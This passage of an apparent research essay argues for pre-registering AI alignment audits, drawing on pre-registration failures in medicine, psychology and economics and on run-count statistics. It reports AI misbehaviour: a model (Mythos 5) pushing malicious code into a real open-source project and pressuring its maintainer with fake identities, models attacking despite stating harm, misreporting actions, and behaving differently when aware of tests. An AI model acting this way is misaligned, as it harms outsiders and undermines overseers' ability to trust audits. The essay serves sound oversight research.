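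The *COMPare* team then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none, while *The Lancet* published 16 out of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. All five journals had endorsed a reporting guideline that tells authors to declare such changes. In replies that the team collected, some editors defended the changes themselves, arguing that plans can turn out to be wrong and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". This is a good reason to let researchers depart from a plan, but the letters had complained only about undisclosed departures.

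Psychologists did no better at first. The journal *Psychological Science* began awarding badges to pre-registered articles in 2015, without reviewing the plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined every article with a badge up to November 2017. They excluded 11 of the 38 plans because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan or because the plan lacked basic details such as a sample size or a statistical analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, 2 followed their plans completely and 1 disclosed all its deviations. The other 24 each had at least one deviation that their authors hadn't fully disclosed, most often in the analysis or in the rules for excluding data.

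Some of these deviations were harmless. Claesen and colleagues counted typing errors, and one disclosed deviation was testing 81 children instead of the planned 80. But they also gave authors the benefit of the doubt whenever a plan was too vague to compare with the paper, which made adherence to the plans look better than it was.

The problem extended beyond the early adopters. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024), an audit of 300 studies, found that plans often lacked methodological detail and that researchers often deviated from them without disclosing it. In economics, Brodeur and colleagues found that about a third of the estimates in registered articles used outcomes that the registration didn't describe. Some registrations were so broad that almost any outcome would have fitted. Registering "health outcomes" rather than the incidence of cardiac arrest, for example,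 leaves a researcher free to choose among dozens of measures. In sports science, Bennett and colleagues found that in 93 (69%) of the 134 registered papers that stated a hypothesis, the original registration contained either no hypothesis or a different one.

### A retracted paper about rigour

In November 2023, a group that included some of the best-known advocates of pre-registration published what looked like proof that their reforms worked. *High replicability of newly-discovered social-behavioral findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) described 16 new experimental findings from four laboratories that had used large samples, open methods and pre-registration. The laboratories reported that 86% of the effects held up when they repeated the experiments.

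The Center for Open Science promotes pre-registration, and its executive director co-wrote the paper. Its announcement, *The reforms are working*, presented the result as an answer to people who think findings about human behaviour are inherently hard to replicate. Other researchers cited the figure. The introduction to *Registered report: Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration* uses it as evidence that pre-registration and similar practices can drastically raise replication rates.

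Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024), in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, objected that the project had originally set out to test whether merely studying an effect scientifically might make it weaker, rather than to study replicability. The team had not pre-registered the analyses of replicability, although it stated in the paper that it had. The comparison to earlier research was also problematic because the paper's measure of replicability differed in three ways from the measures used in earlier studies, as Jessica Hullman (2023), a computer scientist, explained in a blog post on the critique.

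The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in September 2024. According to the *Retraction Note* (2024), the editors upheld concerns that the authors had misstated what the study was designed to test, had chosen outcomes and analyses when they already knew the data, and had reported both incompletely. The authors agreed to the retraction because their statements about pre-registration were incorrect, but disputed the other concerns.

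Hullman, who became one of the reviewers in the investigation, writes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024) that she searched for the registrations also claimed in the paper for the project's pilot studies and found only a handful. Two of the journal's original reviewers had already complained about the lack of detail on the pilots.

Pre-registration was useful here even though its own advocates failed to do it properly. The critics could prove their case because the team had put its plans and project files online. Registration did not stop the team from changing its question or alert the journal to the change, but it let outsiders show what had happened, with months of work. A developer's audit plan that stays inside the company would not let outsiders do this.

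### Weak theories

Another objection, made by critics such as the psychologists Aba Szollosi and Chris Donkin, is that registration does not repair a weak theory, even when researchers follow their plans exactly. How strongly a result supports a theory depends on whether the theory required that result. Registering the prediction in the erotic-picture experiment would have made luck a less plausible explanation, but the result would still have been poor evidence for a theory that could also have explained the opposite result.

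Szollosi and Donkin also question the distinction between confirmatory and exploratory analysis, on which pre-registration relies. *Preregistration in diverse contexts* notes this while proposing a registration template for cognitive modelling. If a theory makes a precise prediction, it is hard to see why the evidence should be weaker because someone worked out the prediction after collecting the data.

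The usual reply is that pre-registration was only meant to address the problem that readers can't see how many analyses the researchers tried. The objection to separating confirmatory from exploratory work is right about sharp predictions, but few theories in psychology make them. When a theory is looser, readers need to know whether the researchers chose their prediction before or after seeing the data, because they could have justified several different predictions.

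Andrew Gelman, commenting on Hullman's post, takes a position between the two. He likes and uses pre-registration, but thinks its supporters have sometimes sold it as a set of steps that produces solid science without any rethinking of theory or measurement. He sees its main benefit as indirect, because it makes impressive results harder to get from a sloppy study and so gives researchers less reason to run one.

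I think the same limit applies to audits.

Registering a scenario in advance doesn't make it a better test if an honest model and a saboteur would behave the same way in it.

### When registration has made a difference

Registration has the best record where the plan was specific, someone other than the researchers checked it, and the researchers faced consequences for departing from it. The evidence for each condition is uneven.

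Specific plans leave researchers less room for choice, and a registry's format affects how specific plans are. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* compares 53 plans written in a loose format with 53 written in a structured one, which came with detailed instructions and an independent check for completeness. If you picked one plan of each kind at random, the structured plan would be more restrictive about three times out of four, counting ties as half. Neither format closed off every choice. It is less clear that specificity changes results. Brodeur and colleagues found fewer signs of selection in trials with a pre-analysis plan, but no clear difference in p-hacking between trials with specific descriptions of outcomes and trials with vague ones.

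A check for completeness doesn't seem to be enough either. Some of the pre-registered studies in van den Akker and colleagues' comparison had won prizes in the scheme that used the structured format, yet the pre-registered group as a whole had no fewer positive results than the other studies. Registered reports, where the gap in positive results was large, add reviewers who can reject the plan on its merits and a journal that has committed to publishing the outcome. Nobody has separated the effects of these two features, and researchers' choice of format may explain part of the gap.

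Someone also has to compare the finished work with the plan. This is feasible, since Goldacre and colleagues needed one to seven hours per trial. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that economics journals could ask authors to submit the plan with the paper, and have referees or the staff who already verify data compare the two. They would still let authors publish unplanned analyses, as long as readers could tell which ones were unplanned.

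Such a check achieves little if failing it has no consequence. The 58 trials in *COMPare* were already in the journals their researchers had wanted, and most of the correction letters were never published. Protzko and colleagues had their paper retracted, but Gelman points out that many published papers have similar faults, and that retraction is too rare and too laborious to deal with them all. In a registered report the consequence comes before publication, because researchers who abandon the plan can lose the journal's promise to publish.

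Making plans compulsory might weaken them. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefits they observed came from researchers who had mostly chosen to write a plan, and might not last if journals required one from everybody. Detailed plans take time to write, and people who write them only to satisfy a rule can keep them vague. Alignment audits also have no journal editor to review them before readers see them. If the developer runs the audit, writes the plan and publishes the system card, only the developer can tell whether the audit matched the plan.

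## Writing the audit plan before the tests

A plan for an alignment audit has to settle, before the first run, the choices that an auditor could otherwise make after seeing the results. Suppose an outside auditor wants to know whether a new model sabotages safety research, as AISI did with Opus 4.5. A complete plan might contain these entries:

| Item | Entry in the example plan |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The model sabotages fewer than 0.5% of the safety research tasks it attempts |
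| Model version | The release candidate, by version number; a retrained model needs a new audit |
| Scenarios | A program draws a new combination of research aim, activity and working arrangement for every run |
| Harness | One named version of the software, with fixed tools, instructions and token budget |
| Judge criteria | A judge model flags suspicious work under written criteria; two people then read each flagged transcript separately |
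| Number of runs | 598 attempted tasks |
| Exclusions | Refusals, and crashes before the model has acted; a new run replaces each one, and the auditor reports how many there were |
| Stopping rule | Stop at 598 attempted tasks, whatever has turned up |
| Decision rule | With no confirmed sabotage, the audit supports the claim; with one case or more, it does not |
| Action | After one case or more, the developer postpones the release until it has explained them and a fresh audit supports the claim |

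The claim is about a rate because no number of clean runs could show that a model never sabotages anything. It also has to specify the tasks the rate covers. If the claim left out the words "it attempts", a model that refused every task would pass.

Exclusions need care because a failed run can hide misbehaviour. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tested AI agents on a simulated company database and counted a run as damaging if the agent made a forbidden change and then crashed. Excluding every crashed run would have removed those cases.

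An auditor can set the decision rule for what the evidence supports, but only the developer, or a regulator with power over it, can take an action such as postponing a release. If the developer hasn't agreed to the action in the last row, a bad result has no fixed consequence.

### What AISI and others put in a plan

AISI prepares its plans before it gets access to a model. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how staff write, review and approve the experiments, together with a draft of the report, before they start setting up the model. The plan has four parts:

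- background, including how the risk could lead to harm
- methods, covering the tasks, baselines, scoring and analysis
- guidelines for elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model
- the expected form of the results, including the headline claims

AISI calls this pre-registration, but its reasons for doing it are mostly practical. Developers often give AISI little time before a release. If staff have already designed everything, they can begin at once and still leave time for research directors and outside advisers to check the work. The three aims AISI lists do not include preventing selective reporting.

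Drafting the claims early can also expose a test that is too small to support them. If the draft calls sabotage "rare" and the plan allows for 50 runs, a reviewer can point out that even 50 runs without sabotage would not rule out a 5% rate.

The plan leaves out the final prompts, the final setup and settings such as the randomness of the model's answers. This makes sense for capability tests, which AISI mainly had in mind, because testers want the model's best performance and can't know which prompt will produce it until they have tried the model. AISI tunes its prompts on one set of tasks and measures performance on another, so that the tuning doesn't inflate the score. In an alignment audit, a prompt can provoke or suppress misbehaviour, so a plan without the prompts leaves one of the most important choices open. The auditor could reduce this problem with the same kind of split, adjusting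 the prompts on an older model and a set of practice scenarios, then freezing them before receiving the new model, much as Thomas and colleagues did in their next-model study.

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more formal protocol for AI evaluations in general. It has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At step 3.2, when the planning is complete, the evaluators submit the plan to a repository that records the date. They can make it public, keep it private or share it only with a trusted reviewer. At step 6.4, they add the final report and explain every deviation from the plan.

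The protocol allows changes between those two steps. Evaluators run pilot tests at step 4.1 and may adjust the procedure if they find problems. At step 5.1 they look through the data for unexpected patterns and may adjust the analysis. Gelman and Loken warned about this second kind of adjustment. Much of the protection therefore depends on an honest explanation at the end.

Carro and colleagues also ask evaluators to separate the purpose of a project from its technical objective, and to say which quantity they will estimate. This applies even to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Carro and colleagues want red teams to estimate the risk from the faults they find, based on how likely and how serious each one is, rather than find as many as possible.

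The protocol has little track record. Its creators illustrate it with six cases, but five apply it to studies that other people had already carried out, and the sixth is hypothetical. They say it doesn't suit purely exploratory work or evaluations on very short timelines. Alignment audits before a release are often both. The Opus 4.5 evaluation, for example, lasted eight days. AISI's practice of writing the plan before getting access would solve the time problem, but not the exploration problem.

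In their proposal for auditing AI companies, Brundage and colleagues devote only a few sentences to pre-registration. They want auditors to specify their questions, metrics and criteria for success before anyone knows the results. Since the proposal covers unintended behaviour by AI systems, this recommendation would apply to alignment audits. They also want auditors to be free to choose their own metrics and to change the scope during the audit, because a company could otherwise keep its commitments on paper while nobody examined its most serious risks.

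These two demands are compatible if the auditor can only add questions, labels the additions as exploratory and still answers the original ones. Without these limits, the demands would conflict, because an auditor could change the scope to drop a question that was going badly.

AISI's practice is strongest on timing and *PREP-Eval* on deviations, while Brundage and colleagues are clearest that the success criteria must come first. None of the three descriptions of pre-registration includes a commitment about what the developer will do after a bad result. Carro and colleagues deliberately leave out deployment decisions because the acceptable error rate depends on the use. A 1% error rate may be tolerable in image-sorting software but catastrophic in a self-driving car.

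### How many runs are enough

The example plan has 598 runs because the auditor wants at most a 5% chance of seeing no misbehaviour when the rate of misbehaviour, *p*, is 0.5%. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so *n* must be at least log(0.05) / log(0.995), which is 597.6. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to plan audits that test whether an AI research agent could have reached its result without its experiments.

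Here, "95% confidence" means that if a model misbehaves in at least 0.5% of runs, an auditor who follows the rule will pass it at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a model that passes has a 95% chance of misbehaving in less than 0.5% of runs, because that probability also depends on how common bad models are.

If a single hit fails the audit, a good model can easily fail. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, well within the claim, still has a 45% chance of producing at least one hit in 598 runs. The auditor can allow one hit, but then needs more runs. The chance of at most one hit is (1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which falls to 5% at 947 runs. A model with a rate of 0.1% would pass that test 76% of the time.

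Either rule is sound if the auditor chooses it beforehand. Suppose the auditor plans for 598 clean runs, gets one hit, decides it was probably a fluke, and switches to the 947-run rule because it seems fairer. If the next 349 runs are clean, the total is one hit in 947, which the second rule allows. But the whole procedure passes a model with a rate of 0.5% about 7.6% of the time.

The extra errors come from bad models that have no hits in the first 598 runs but would have two or more in the next 349. The 947-run rule alone would fail these models, but the flexible auditor stops after 598 runs and passes them. The auditor therefore has two chances to pass a bad model, and the error rates of the two rules partly add up. Adding a third option, which allows two hits in 1,258 runs, would raise the error rate to 9.4%.

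An auditor who wants the option of continuing can write it into the plan and pay for it with a larger sample:

| Rule | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hits in 598 runs | 5.0% | 55% |
| At most one hit in 947 | 5.0% | 76% |
| No hits in 598; after one hit, continue to 947 and allow no more | 7.6% | 78% |
| No hits in 700; after one hit, continue to 1,031 and allow no more | 5.0% | 75% |

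The last rule works like the improvised one, but its actual error rate matches the one the auditor reports. Khurdi more simply committed in advance to 32 runs instead of 16 on the most important task for the larger models. The reason given in the plan was that collecting more data only when the result looks imprecise is still a choice influenced by the result.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

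The calculation assumes that runs are independent. This is reasonable if each run has its own scenario, but scenarios take work to write, and auditors often run the same ones many times. Suppose an auditor runs 46 scenarios 13 times each, which also makes 598 runs. Suppose the model misbehaves only in an unusual 1% of possible scenarios, and in half of the runs of those. Its overall rate of misbehavior is then 0.5%. With 598 different scenarios, the chance of seeing no misbehavior is the expected 5%. With 46 scenarios, there is a 63% chance that none of them is of the unusual kind, in which case running each one 13 times will not reveal any misbehavior.

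Statisticians measure this clustering with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if the scenario makes no difference to the model's chance of misbehaving and 1 if the scenario fully determines whether it does. In the invented example it is about 0.5. Khurdi measured it in real agents, which worked through 20 customer-service and technical-support tasks in the simulated company and could do irreversible damage, such as deleting records they were not supposed to touch. Across 100 combinations of model and task, the correlation for damage was 0.21. If sabotage clustered to that degree and its true rate were 0.5%, the chance of 598 clean runs from 46 scenarios would be about 25%, five times the chance the auditor had reported.

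An auditor who wants to know which scenarios are dangerous still has to repeat them, because a dangerous scenario can produce a clean run. Khurdi found no task on which a held-out model did damage every time. Among the combinations that produced damage during development, a single run was clean 80% of the time. An auditor who wants to estimate an overall rate should use the runs on new scenarios instead. The auditor can also narrow the claim, since 598 clean runs spread evenly among the 46 scenarios do support a claim about only those scenarios.

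The calculation also assumes that the judge model catches every case of sabotage and that the audited model behaves as it would outside a test. If a positive control shows that the judge catches only 80% of cases, the auditor needs 748 clean runs to support the same claim. If the audited model privately considered whether it was being tested in 29% of runs (Anthropic's estimate for Mythos Preview) and behaved perfectly in all of them, only about 425 of the 598 runs would show how it ordinarily behaves. Those runs could rule out a sabotage rate of 0.7% but not 0.5%.

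In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that regulation should require developers to publish and justify a list of such assumptions. Outside experts would review the list, and regulators would halt development if the justification was inadequate. The paper is mostly about tests of capability. A developer who infers from these tests that a model is safe assumes that the testers have thought of every way it could do harm, that a model unable to do the test tasks could not do the dangerous ones either, and that the testers have brought out its full abilities. Predictions about future models need further assumptions, for example that warning signs will appear early enough to act on.

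They think several of the assumptions can be justified for misuse by people, since testers can study what a human attacker would try. For AI systems acting on their own, they currently see no way to justify most of the assumptions, because a system might cause harm in ways no tester had imagined. They acknowledge that a regulator who applied the rule strictly to high-risk systems would have to halt a good deal of development immediately. Developers who reject that conclusion could still accept the first half of the proposal, since listing an audit's assumptions takes little effort and helps readers see where to look for mistakes. An alignment audit would need a different list, with evaluation awareness near the top.

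### Changing a plan after the tests have begun

Plans run into unforeseen problems, so auditors should be able to fix a broken tool or correct a bad criterion. Four studies from 2026 handled such changes in different ways. None is an alignment audit of a frontier model, but their methods would apply to one.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models withhold from patients medical information that they would give to doctors. An appendix compares each registered test with the test as run. The plan called for a detailed evaluation of all 3,600 responses in the main run and excluded pilot data. Only 245 of those responses received one, and another 540 scores came from a pilot. Gringras also added a general instruction to the prompts and scored GPT-5.2's empty answers, which the plan had excluded, as the worst possible omission. Nearly all of these answers were empty because the model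 had hit a length limit. When they are excluded, as registered, the first hypothesis holds for five of the six models, but not for GPT-5.2.

The most important row in the table concerns a check that never took place. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the detailed evaluation, and Gringras had planned to compare its scores with those of physicians and revise its instructions if they agreed poorly. But the model and the physicians both scored only seven responses. On a scale from 0 to 4, the model gave these an average omission score of 1.43, while the two physicians, who used a more lenient scoring guide, gave 0.14 and 0.00. The average gap between what patients and doctors receive was 0.38 points in the detailed evaluation and 0.22 when scored by a different judge model, whose scores the physicians did check. Disclosing the missing check doesn't make up for it, but it gives readers a reason to rely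 more on the smaller figure.

A dated log is another way to record changes. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, studied how far the rankings of language-processing systems depend on the scoring rules when the systems' outputs stay the same. They logged 147 amendments and how they had verified each one. They also halted four defective launches and kept their failed predictions on record. In one case, they had expected a correlation of at least 0.7 between two quantities and found one of −0.96, though they concluded that the test had been too badly designed to settle anything.

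Few readers will work through a log of 147 entries to find the ones that matter. Lu and colleagues summarize each entry in one line, and disclose the amendments that affected a hypothesis where they discuss that hypothesis. An auditor with a log that long should probably also report what they would have concluded under the original plan.

Khurdi adopted a stricter rule for the harness. It used four models for development and reserved three others for the final tests. If the harness was repaired after one of those three had run, that model would no longer count as held out, and that part of the study would have to start again on a fresh model. This discourages adjusting the software until the results look right. An auditor asked about one particular model can't substitute another, but could apply the rule to scenarios, discarding those already run after any repair and drawing new ones.

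The plan also set conditions for abandoning each finding, including a result that Khurdi had favoured. During development, models from one family had made a forbidden change while stating that they had refused to make it. To count as general, the pattern had to be the most common form of damage in at least one of the two large held-out models. It appeared once in one of them and never in the other, so Khurdi reported it as specific to one family.

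Even this plan had gaps. One criterion required a single clean run to miss damage more than half the time, on a "pooled" average. That average is 57.5%, which passes, if every combination of model and task has equal weight, but 49.4%, which fails, if every damaging run does. Khurdi noticed the ambiguity only after the data were in, and reported both figures without choosing between them. Khurdi also kept two sets of held-out runs that had too many errors under the study's own rules, but disclosed this and recalculated the result without them.

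An abandoned audit is harder to deal with, because it may leave no trace in the report. Ning and colleagues address this with an error budget. Their protocol fixes an overall chance of error, 5% in their main cases, and divides it among the planned tests. Every confirmatory audit uses up its share as soon as it starts, even if it crashes or is never completed.

In the sabotage example, an auditor might allow five attempts. If each attempt has 598 runs, a model with a true sabotage rate of 0.5% has a 23% chance of passing at least one. If the auditor instead limits the chance of passing such a model to 1% per attempt, each attempt needs 919 clean runs, and the chance that the model passes any of the five stays below 5%. Abandoning an attempt that is going badly gives the auditor no advantage, because the remaining attempts are no easier to pass.

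The budget works only if someone knows how many audits have started. Ning and colleagues therefore want an independent authority to approve each plan and hold the records, although in their own trials they collected and checked the records themselves. They also amended a rule about runs that timed out, and reported that the decision was the same under the old and new rules.

### Whether a decision rule binds the developer

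On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its results in safety tests. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had been expected to launch it in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

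Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that they tested whether the model kept to what it was authorised to do and whether it reported its own actions accurately. Both are questions for an alignment audit, and the case shows that poor results can stop a planned release.

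It is unclear whether OpenAI had published the bar before running the tests. Jain gave reasons that compared the model with an earlier one, not with a fixed limit. Developers' published safety frameworks would not necessarily have settled the matter either. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Barnett and Thiergart described them in 2024, tied action to dangerous capabilities, whereas Astra fell short because of how it tended to behave.

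A rule binds a developer only if other people could tell that the developer had broken it. If OpenAI's bar for releasing Astra 6.1 was private, the company could have lowered it slightly and released the model, and nobody outside would have known. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for a decision that appears to have been its own, but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

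"No worse than the predecessor" would also need more detail to serve as a decision rule. Suppose two models behave equally well, each overstepping its instructions in 2% of runs. If the auditor tests each model 1,000 times, the newer one will look worse nearly half the time by chance. With two independent tests of this kind, it will look worse on at least one about 72% of the time. So the developer would have to state in advance how large a difference counts. A comparative rule also depends on how good the predecessor was, so a series of poor models could lower the standard without anyone deciding to.

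Publishing a threshold in advance doesn't guarantee that it will determine the decision. When Opus 4.5 roughly reached Anthropic's benchmark thresholds for automating AI research, the company turned to its staff survey to rule out the danger. This was not necessarily a breach, because a score that fails to rule out a danger doesn't prove that the danger exists, but the thresholds left open what would happen once a model reached them. A developer could specify, alongside each threshold, what further evidence it would accept, what that evidence would have to show, and who would judge it.

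## Unplanned findings and the secrecy of test plans

The most serious objection to registering audits is that a fixed plan suits questions someone has already thought of, while an alignment audit is partly a search for behaviour nobody has anticipated. An auditor could carry out the plan perfectly and still miss the behaviour that matters. Short deadlines make this worse, because each day spent on planned runs in an eight-day audit leaves less time to follow up a strange transcript.

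Registration could also change what people get credit for. Once a plan defines a complete audit, an auditor who finishes it is safe from blame, and a developer can present the finished plan as proof of safety. Findings from outside the plan are labelled "exploratory", which gives a developer who dislikes them a respectable reason to discount them.

Recent discoveries give the objection some support. Anthropic found Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour by monitoring internal use, after its planned review had recommended going ahead. The refusals in AISI's November audit were also unexpected.

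The usual reply is that auditors should explore without restriction, label what they find as exploratory, and then run a registered test of it on scenarios that played no part in the discovery. They need the registered test because a search across many scenarios tends to pick out results that are extreme by chance. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of misbehaving in any run, whatever the scenario, and an auditor runs each of 50 scenarios 20 times. There is a 55% chance that at least one scenario will show misbehaviour in four or more of its 20 runs, an apparent rate of 20% or higher. In fresh runs of that scenario, the rate would fall back to about 5%.

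### A finding nobody planned

The July 2026 incident is a good test of both the objection and the reply. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing hacking skill, and ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff traced it to Claude Mythos 5, which had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

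Staff then searched all 122 runs, using automated scans and manual review. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Nine in 43 is about 21%, but this is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to believe the task had no legitimate solution, though the same behaviour appeared in some runs with complete instructions.

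A general security alarm caught this behaviour three days after it began. Free exploration by alignment researchers didn't catch it, and a registered alignment plan would not have either, since AISI was not running an alignment audit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed this incident and some of the company's own on weak operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier system cards, so an auditor who had read those cards could have planned a test.

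Open-ended searches can also miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for past cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases but overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. Staff noticed that set only in August, while collecting material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

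### Replaying the incident

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so one possible explanation was that it had mistaken them for part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the incident.

On long tasks, the harness periodically replaces the model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They let the model continue from each edited summary, while AISI's version of Petri simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from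 no clarifications to all 16. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would do harm and was out of scope, but it went on attacking. With all 16, it continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

An honest mistake is therefore a poor explanation, at least on its own, because better information changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. The fall from 25 runs to 3 suggests that a plain prohibition affects behaviour much more than facts about who might get hurt. AISI had not included such a prohibition in the original test because earlier experience had not made it clear that models with alignment training needed one.

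Järviniemi and colleagues prefer to explain the behaviour as motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task acceptably. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than any other model in the comparison. This is suggestive, but the researchers compiled the list from models' answers, so a model that supplied more of the entries would tend to score higher.

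Some results also depended on the kinds of choice a registered plan would settle. Six of seven models often attacked even though they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. Only three showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour when the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real. The researchers also left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. They report the results for the second question and for Astra in an appendix, so readers can see how much these choices mattered.

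### From one incident to a planned test

Replaying one transcript can't show how widespread a behaviour is. AISI therefore used an automated pipeline to write 100 new scenarios. Each one gave the model a hacking challenge with a defined target and a history of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether it went after outsiders instead. Everything took place in simulation. AISI ran this kind of test on GPT-6 Astra before its release, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes, and Järviniemi and colleagues later reported results for eight models:

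| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | under 10% |

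The July incident was clearly not a fluke, but the low rates should be read with caution. Opus 4.8 ran out of space in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate might have been higher in longer tests. The two models that scored zero also differed in their reasoning. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly about the harm or the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5's was mostly about practical obstacles. Those obstacles might not stop a more capable version of GPT-5.5.

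Defenders of registration recommend a similar sequence. To make the last step confirmatory, an auditor would register the judge's criteria, a decision rule and the program that writes the scenarios before running the next model.

It is slow, however, and a developer that plans to release a model next week will not wait months for it. AISI published its Astra results two months after the incident and the full investigation almost three months after. It had also paused its riskiest cyber tests, and could resume most evaluation work only at the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

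An auditor could save time by registering a general plan for follow-up tests before the audit begins. In an eight-day audit, the plan might reserve the last two days for the most serious unplanned finding and specify how many runs to do and how to draw new scenarios. The auditor couldn't write the judge's criteria until they knew what to look for, but could still register them before the follow-up runs. Reserving those days would leave two fewer for exploration.

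### When one event is enough

Some findings should count without replication. A single verified transcript showed that Mythos 5 could target a real person under those conditions, and no number of later clean runs could disprove that. A failed replication would often mean little, since a rare behaviour can easily fail to appear in a few hundred runs.

Both organisations acted before they knew how common the behaviour was. AISI stopped every run of the evaluation within about an hour of the alert, and it also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. Anthropic announced changes to its practices on 31 August, while its detailed analysis was still under way.

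Auditors can write a rule for such cases in advance by defining the cases by their consequences. For example, a plan could require auditors to stop the audit and notify the developer's leadership the same day after any attempt to harm someone outside the test. They would not need to foresee how the attempt might happen. The rule should still require two people to read the transcript first, because apparent misconduct can turn out to be a misunderstanding, as seems to have happened with the flagged runs in AISI's November audit.

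Claims about how often or why a model misbehaves still need new tests, which may be impossible to run under the original conditions. AISI could not responsibly give Mythos 5 unrestricted internet access again, so it used simulations, which some models recognised as simulations.

### Tests that the model recognises

Anthropic published its own assessment on 23 October, alongside AISI's. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) counts the same nine runs. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the model's behaviour to be severe. According to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026), the two organisations disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

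Järviniemi and colleagues can't rule out the second possibility. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified the run as an alignment test 45% of the time. Later Anthropic models, which attacked rarely or never, suspected an alignment test much more often.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had met the same difficulty when it tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The model learned from its context that high scores might lead to the removal of some of its abilities or block its release. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of awareness of alignment evaluation in the model's reasoning in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% in the counterfactual samples. This contrast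 suggests that the model recognised the test from the threat itself. If so, keeping the test plan secret would not have helped.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse, because a model that thinks the people in a scenario are simulated may treat them worse than it would treat real people. This makes GPT-6 Astra's 32% hard to interpret, since the model usually stated, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated.

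Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 wrongly said that real people were part of a simulation. OpenAI has also reported signs of such beliefs in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work is real. This caution is sensible, but 32% is still not an estimate of what Astra would do outside a test. A plan could require the auditor to report the rate with and without the runs in which the model said it was in a simulation, much as METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon under three ways of treating cheating.

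### What a published plan gives away

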